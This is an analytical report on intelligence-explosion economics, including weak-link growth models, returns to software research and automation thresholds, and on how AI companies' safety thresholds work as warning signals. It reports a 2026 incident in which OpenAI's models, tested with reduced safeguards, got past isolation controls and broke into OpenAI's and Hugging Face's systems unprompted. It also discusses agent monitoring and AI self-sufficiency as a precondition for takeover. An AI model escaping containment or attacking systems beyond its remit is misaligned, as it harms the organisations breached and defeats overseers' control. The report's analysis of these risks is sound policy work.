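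Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, works out how fast is fast enough for AI research alone in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If L is the number of human researchers and h is the share of tasks that only people can do, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

$$\frac{L}{h^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

This ceiling must more than double each time the total research done so far doubles. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, AI has to take over at least 24 percent of the remaining human tasks per doubling. The minimum rises to 29 percent if σ is 0.5 and to 43 percent if σ is 0.2. People can always keep some tasks, as long as their share keeps shrinking at this pace.

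Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining tasks per doubling, well above the minimum. He bases it on METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete half of the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes a little under half of the increase to better software and the rest to more computing power. But the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be below the minimum, and the method assumes that a task is hard for AI only because it takes people a long time. That assumption is much safer for AI research than for biology. Preparing a tissue sample, for example, may take a person ten minutes, so by this measure AI should have automated it long ago.

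Automation may also fail to keep up its pace. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI learns new tasks from data that the economy generates, and automation is always slow in the long run. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If that share were one divided by the number of years, for example, it would be 10 percent after ten years and 1 percent after 100. Yet growth in the model still explodes once the economy can reinvest in machines. Automation that looks slow in years isn't necessarily slow per doubling of research, because faster growth makes the doublings arrive sooner.

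### Telling the two kinds of model apart

Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model also has a feedback loop through research and can produce explosive growth. The disagreement over how likely the conditions for such growth are comes mostly from differences in the inputs.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.2 or 0.3, whereas Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent threshold assumes that it is one. Jones and Tonetti also let the automated share rise at a pace based on American industry since 1950, while Davidson and colleagues choose a share and work out what follows. Both results could be correct, because the threshold describes what would happen if AI could automate that share, while Jones and Tonetti's slower projection is closer to what would happen if AI were like earlier machines.

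One assumption in the weak-link model favours growth. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti state that the tasks machines take over next have, on average, the highest labour costs, because people are least productive at them. If AI instead took over tasks people already do cheaply, the remaining bottlenecks would be more expensive and growth would be even slower.

One way to test σ is to track shares of spending. Computers' share of American income has fallen, which supports weak links, at least for past technology, since the share would have stayed constant if σ were one. An AI company could look for the same pattern in its own research budget, but it would have to follow the same set of tasks throughout. Otherwise, spending on newly automated tasks would add to the total and hide any decline.

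The second measurement is how fast people's share of the work is shrinking. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. These data are close to what his model requires, but the company has published only overall shares. A similar list for chip research would be even more useful to anyone who accepts Davidson and colleagues' weights, because under those weights automating a few percentage points of chip research counts for as much as automating a large part of software research.

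These two measurements wouldn't be enough without a third, the returns to research. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth wouldn't explode if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, even if AI automated nearly all the weak links.

### How uncertain the returns to software are

Economists who study AI usually state the returns to software research as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This number corresponds to 1/β in the explosion condition, so a value above one means software research could sustain its own acceleration if AI did all of it.

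Tadepalli collected the estimates in the table or made them himself. For each estimate, the last two columns use Davidson and colleagues' formula to give the share of software research that AI would have to automate to reach the line.

| Area of software | Estimated returns | Range | Share needed, software alone | Share needed with 5% automation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Not possible | 81% |
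| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% | 63% |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% | 56% |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% | 53% |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% | 36% |

Four of the five ranges include one, so the data can't establish whether the true values for those areas of software are above or below one. The required share also varies widely. Under the highest central estimate, an explosion could happen while people still did nearly half of all software research, but under the lowest, software would not explode by itself.

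Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 comes from dividing two growth rates. He estimates that better software has increased the amount of AI work a chip can do about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. A small error in either rate could move the result across the threshold. His main source for the first rate is the falling price of running openly available models on graduate-level science questions between April 2024 and November 2025. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, so the two rates cover different periods.

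When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, software research led to an explosion in 49 percent of the draws. He cautions that this is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. A more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

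Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain why such estimates are hard to improve with existing data. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. But language models also use ideas from other areas. Their "residual connections", for instance, which let information skip parts of a network, owe a great deal to work in computer vision. Counting only staff and chips at AI companies would similarly leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would probably raise the estimate, since effort there has grown more slowly.

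A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower the estimate. Ho and Whitfill calculate that chips account for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If the AI workforce grows but the number of chips doesn't, the effective returns fall to about a third. The figure for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others also fall below one. Adding 5 percent automation elsewhere would raise the sum to only about 0.96, just below the threshold for an explosion.

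That last calculation is too pessimistic for Davidson and colleagues' model, because the economic loop pays for more chips and hardware research improves them. How far this helps depends on how quickly companies can build factories and power stations. Whitfill and Wu are more pessimistic if labour can't readily replace experiments. They conclude that software progress could then explode on a fixed supply of chips only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI.

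Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to replace some of these assumptions with evidence. One would measure how much progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms, since they would consider a software explosion less likely if most of it came from data. Patel and Han later ran tests on small models and found that most of the progress did come from data. Another experiment would check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could run it at full scale, because it would take as much computing power as training a leading model.

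The most direct evidence so far comes from inside AI companies, and it doesn't show whether they have crossed the threshold for an explosion. The doubling in the pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with a sum of 0.5 in Davidson and colleagues' framework, which would not lead to an explosion. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. In a separate note on the economics of AI improving itself, METR (2026) says the most uncertain link in the loop is the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress. A second doubling, without a matching increase in staff or chips, would be much stronger evidence of an explosion than the first.

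## What each definition implies for risk

AI could do serious harm well before it changes the growth rate. Chad Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Faster growth requires AI to automate the vast majority of weak links, while an attacker has to break only one. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

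The weak-link formula shows how unequal the two effects can be. Suppose software accounts for a share s of all costs, the elasticity of substitution is one half, and the amount of working software changes to x times its original level while everything else stays the same. Output then changes to

$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/x}$$

times its original level. With s at 2 percent, losing 90 percent of software lowers output by 15 percent and losing 99 percent lowers it by 66 percent, compared with the 2 percent gain from unlimited software.

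How long the damage lasts matters as much as its size. If the 99 percent loss lasted one week, it would reduce that year's output by about 1.3 percent, which is less than unlimited software would add in its first year. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for harm that people can't quickly repair, such as a pandemic.

An incident in 2026 supports him on timing. In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. AI could do this even though it had had no large effect on GDP or employment. But the breach is weak evidence about scale, because it doesn't show that damage to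 one link can bring down the rest of an economy.

### What limits an attacker

Attackers have weak links too. To use a new pathogen as a weapon, a group would have to design it, plan its production, obtain materials, grow it and spread it. If each step had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the whole plan would have about a 3 percent chance. If AI made the first two steps certain to succeed, the chance would rise to 12.5 percent, still limited by the three physical steps. If defenders then halved the chance of success at each physical step, the total would fall to 1.6 percent, about half the original risk.

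Cyberattacks involve fewer physical steps, so this protection is weaker against them. But defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI sells AI to defenders, so it has an interest in this view. The reasoning is still plausible, because a software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it.

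Finding a flaw is only part of the defence, because every hospital, bank and power company that uses the software must also install the fix. If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking into each of ten systems, the chance of getting into at least one is 65 percent. Halving the chance for each system still leaves a 40 percent chance overall. The harm from one break-in depends on how well the organisation can contain it.

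### The thresholds in company safety rules

AI companies' safety rules mostly rely on narrow milestones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all include thresholds for AI research, none of which requires AI to automate most fields. The table uses version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's and version 3.1 of Google's.

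| Company | Threshold based on ability | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | AI is a superhuman research scientist | AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Overall AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automation |
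| Google | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

For each company, reaching either threshold is enough, although Google recommends stricter security for the first. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

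The speed thresholds differ greatly. Six months at OpenAI's fivefold pace would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 rate, and much of it might happen before anyone could confirm that the pace had lasted. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling, and it can be met by a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. Google doesn't give a number.

Anthropic's doubling refers to the pace of AI progress. If computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they bring a ninefold increase. Doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold increase in one year instead of two. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. That reading would give an earlier date, since faster researchers may still have to wait for experiments.

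Anthropic's threshold covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and could speed up the others. If automating any one field on such a list is enough, adding a field can bring forward the date the threshold is reached but never delay it, and the reverse is true if every field must be automated.

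The biology and cybersecurity thresholds are narrower than a whole field. OpenAI's High level for biology requires a model to give people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. The Critical level requires it either to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat on its own. Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. For new weapons, AI would have to replace a specialist whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need, and perhaps only hundreds of people worldwide have that expertise. Google's threshold concerns AI that helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause severe additional harm.

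OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers AI that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws by itself. At the Critical level, AI can find and exploit flaws by itself in many of the best-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. AI reaches Google's cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. An AI could cross all these thresholds while people still did most research in biology and computer security.

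These definitions also matter outside the companies because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### Thresholds that companies have crossed

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

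People had already disagreed about whether an earlier model met the threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought that if the Hugging Face attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reports the view that meeting it might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. So even when a threshold is detailed, people can disagree about whether a real attack meets it.

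Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced a narrower pause before the company had reached a final decision about Astra. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions when it was used as an agent. The threshold was useful even while OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had crossed it, because the company acted once it could no longer rule this out.

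In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing needs. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety evidence before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Applying that rule would not require deciding whether a model had automated a field.

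Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, in which the company determined that it had met its acceleration threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both conclusions can be true because the threshold applies to the company's progress as a whole.

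Evidence from the summer put Anthropic very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic publicly said the acceleration was less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Such measurements are uncertain by far more than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so nobody can say on which day the company crossed it.

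Using expectations lets Anthropic act earlier, which it has reason to want because it acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and that the filing doesn't include the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects.

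Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research and closer testing of its models' behaviour. It also calls for keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or other AIs. The policy recommends much stricter protections for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt those alone. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy did commit Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones could set the pace.

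Companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that outside evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for dangerous biology and cyber abilities, but none tested it for self-improvement. It also criticises OpenAI for not defining a "superhuman" research scientist. METR's access to Anthropic shows that outside assessment of AI research is possible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, proposing that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents.

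### Harmful and protective fields

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Like Tomašev and colleagues, they expect progress to be uneven, with computational biology speeding up more than drug development.

Political decisions may not speed up at all. To show why this matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They also imagine the same century of technological change with everyone awake only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each new technology and make rules for it.

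Uneven progress means a dangerous technology may arrive before protection against it. In the invented example, AI automates biology in 2036 and clinical medicine in 2045. In the nine years between, AI could do the research needed to design a new pathogen, but people would still have to run the trials of vaccines and treatments. Official procedures could add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

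But new dangers don't always arrive before the protection against them. An untested weapon may not work, so its developers may also need slow experiments. Some protection, such as better air filters, doesn't need a clinical trial. In cybersecurity, attack and defence both depend on software research, so AI may speed up both and leave installing the defences as the main delay.

Google considers this difference when it recommends security for its models. It cites automated defence as a reason not to require very costly protection against the theft of models with dangerous cyber abilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it warns that defences can be hard to build, so a stolen model could be highly damaging. Even so, it recommends the same level of security in both cases, partly because the people AI would help most to make such weapons are unlikely to be able to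 steal a model.

None of the four definitions measures the delay between harm and protection. A majority definition counts biology and clinical medicine equally, so its date doesn't show which was automated first. A value-weighted definition has the same problem, even if it gives clinical medicine much more weight. To estimate the danger, a forecaster would need to compare the dates of particular threats with the dates of the defences against them.

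### Dangers that need breadth

Some dangers would require AI to do a very wide range of work. Ajeya Cotra's test is whether AI is "self-sufficient", able to survive without people by running its own mines, factories and power plants. She thinks AI would probably need to pass this test to deliberately wipe out humanity in pursuit of its own goals, because otherwise it would lose the people who kept it running. A person could use AI to start a pandemic without it being self-sufficient, and an AI that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't need to be self-sufficient either.

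In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, disagree about when such AI might exist. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of it within 20 years is below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never exist.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoid robots is their intelligence, not their bodies. Companies already make thousands of them, so better AI could soon have many bodies to control. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have far better touch and control, and a robot that breaks down after a week isn't a substitute for a person who can work for decades. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after someone builds a good prototype to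 produce the hundred million or billion cheap, durable robots needed.

Lee bases this partly on delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus. Six years later, their maker was much larger, but the robots still weren't everywhere, even though he knew of no major technical obstacle. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99 percent of situations long before they were reliable enough to use widely. Cotra expects AI to become much more capable over the next decade, so past delays may be a poor guide. She also thinks highly intelligent AI might avoid the problem by inventing tiny machines based partly on biology.

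Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on these skills, because chip production is a bottleneck for AI. She also expects AI to get better at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

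Before AI becomes self-sufficient, it might need only a small number of people. Cotra suggests forecasting when an AI population could survive with the help of, say, a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks AI could direct a society of people working this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that it would need tens of millions of people. Even if robots did 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there to do the rest.

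Lee's point about location matters because a small amount of work can require many people. Suppose 10,000 sites each need five minutes of human work a day. That work would fill only about 100 eight-hour shifts, but if each site needs someone on hand, it takes 10,000 people. A forecast based on the share of work left would greatly underestimate how much AI still depended on people.

Automation across many fields could also make other problems harder to manage. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to bring new weapons, new ways to concentrate power, and disputes over the rights of digital beings. Governments might have to deal with many such problems at once, even if AI couldn't survive without people. Automating AI research alone might set off this progress, but the number of automated fields would better show how widely it had spread.

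### The four definitions as warning signals

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act. The table compares the four definitions, with dates from the invented example.

| Definition | Date | How it could be a false alarm | What governments could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research alone | 2029 | Slow experiments or a shortage of chips prevent much acceleration | Set conditions for training, improve security and fund defences |
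| 50 percent of research by value | 2033 | Most of the automated research has little to do with serious harm | Shift money and computing power towards neglected defences |
| Majority of fields | 2034 | The automated fields do little to speed up AI or create weapons | Prepare institutions for change across many fields |
| Every field | 2050 | AI can do all research but has no harmful goals and people use it safely | Keep control over systems that may already be everywhere |

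The AI-research milestone gives the earliest warning of the four, but is probably the most prone to false alarms. Automation might bring only a brief burst of progress, or AI might improve quickly at AI research without becoming dangerous elsewhere. An early warning should come before the danger, so Anthropic's threshold isn't a mistake just because METR judged that the company's July models, which may have crossed it, posed little risk of catastrophe.

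A false alarm is worth accepting if acting on it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose p is the chance that serious harm would follow a warning, r is the share of that harm that action could still prevent, L is the size of the harm and C is the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if

$$p\,r\,L > C.$$

Suppose the AI-research warning has a 20 percent chance of being followed by serious harm, and action at that point could prevent 80 percent of the harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.16. If the every-field warning has a 90 percent chance of being right, but action could then prevent only 5 percent of the harm, the product is 0.045. The AI-research warning is therefore worth more, unless its chance of being right falls below about 6 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that repeated false alarms would make people ignore a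 real one.

Even the warning from the AI-research milestone can come too late. In the example, AI automates software in 2028, a year before it automates AI research, and it could become dangerous at hacking even earlier. A milestone for one field is useful only if the danger comes from that field, which is why companies also have separate thresholds for biology and cybersecurity.

A value-weighted definition could be met long after AI can do the research needed to make a weapon, because that research may be a tiny part of total spending. A forecaster could instead weight fields by the harm they might enable, but a few fields would then dominate, and the milestone would become much like a short list of dangerous abilities. Majority definitions also give late warning of weapons, because the research needed may span only a few fields. They give more warning of dangers that require ability in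 many fields, such as self-sufficient AI, but automating 22 of the OECD's 42 sub-fields wouldn't establish that robots could run a mine.

The point at which AI automates every field of science is too late a milestone for most of these purposes, and may come after AI has become self-sufficient. Cotra's estimate of how many people AI still needs would be more useful, because governments could watch the number fall over several years.

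Several thresholds can also allow a gradual response. When a warning is uncertain, a company can start with modest steps, such as keeping better records and giving outside evaluators access, and halt development only if stronger evidence emerges. Google uses "alert thresholds" to prompt a closer look before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards.

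A single company can do less with an early warning than governments can. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on 12 September, while METR was examining Anthropic's own acceleration, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow improvements in AI. Anthropic could slow down alone, but it couldn't make its competitors do the same. A government or an agreement between companies could, if the warning left enough time to negotiate and enforce the rules.
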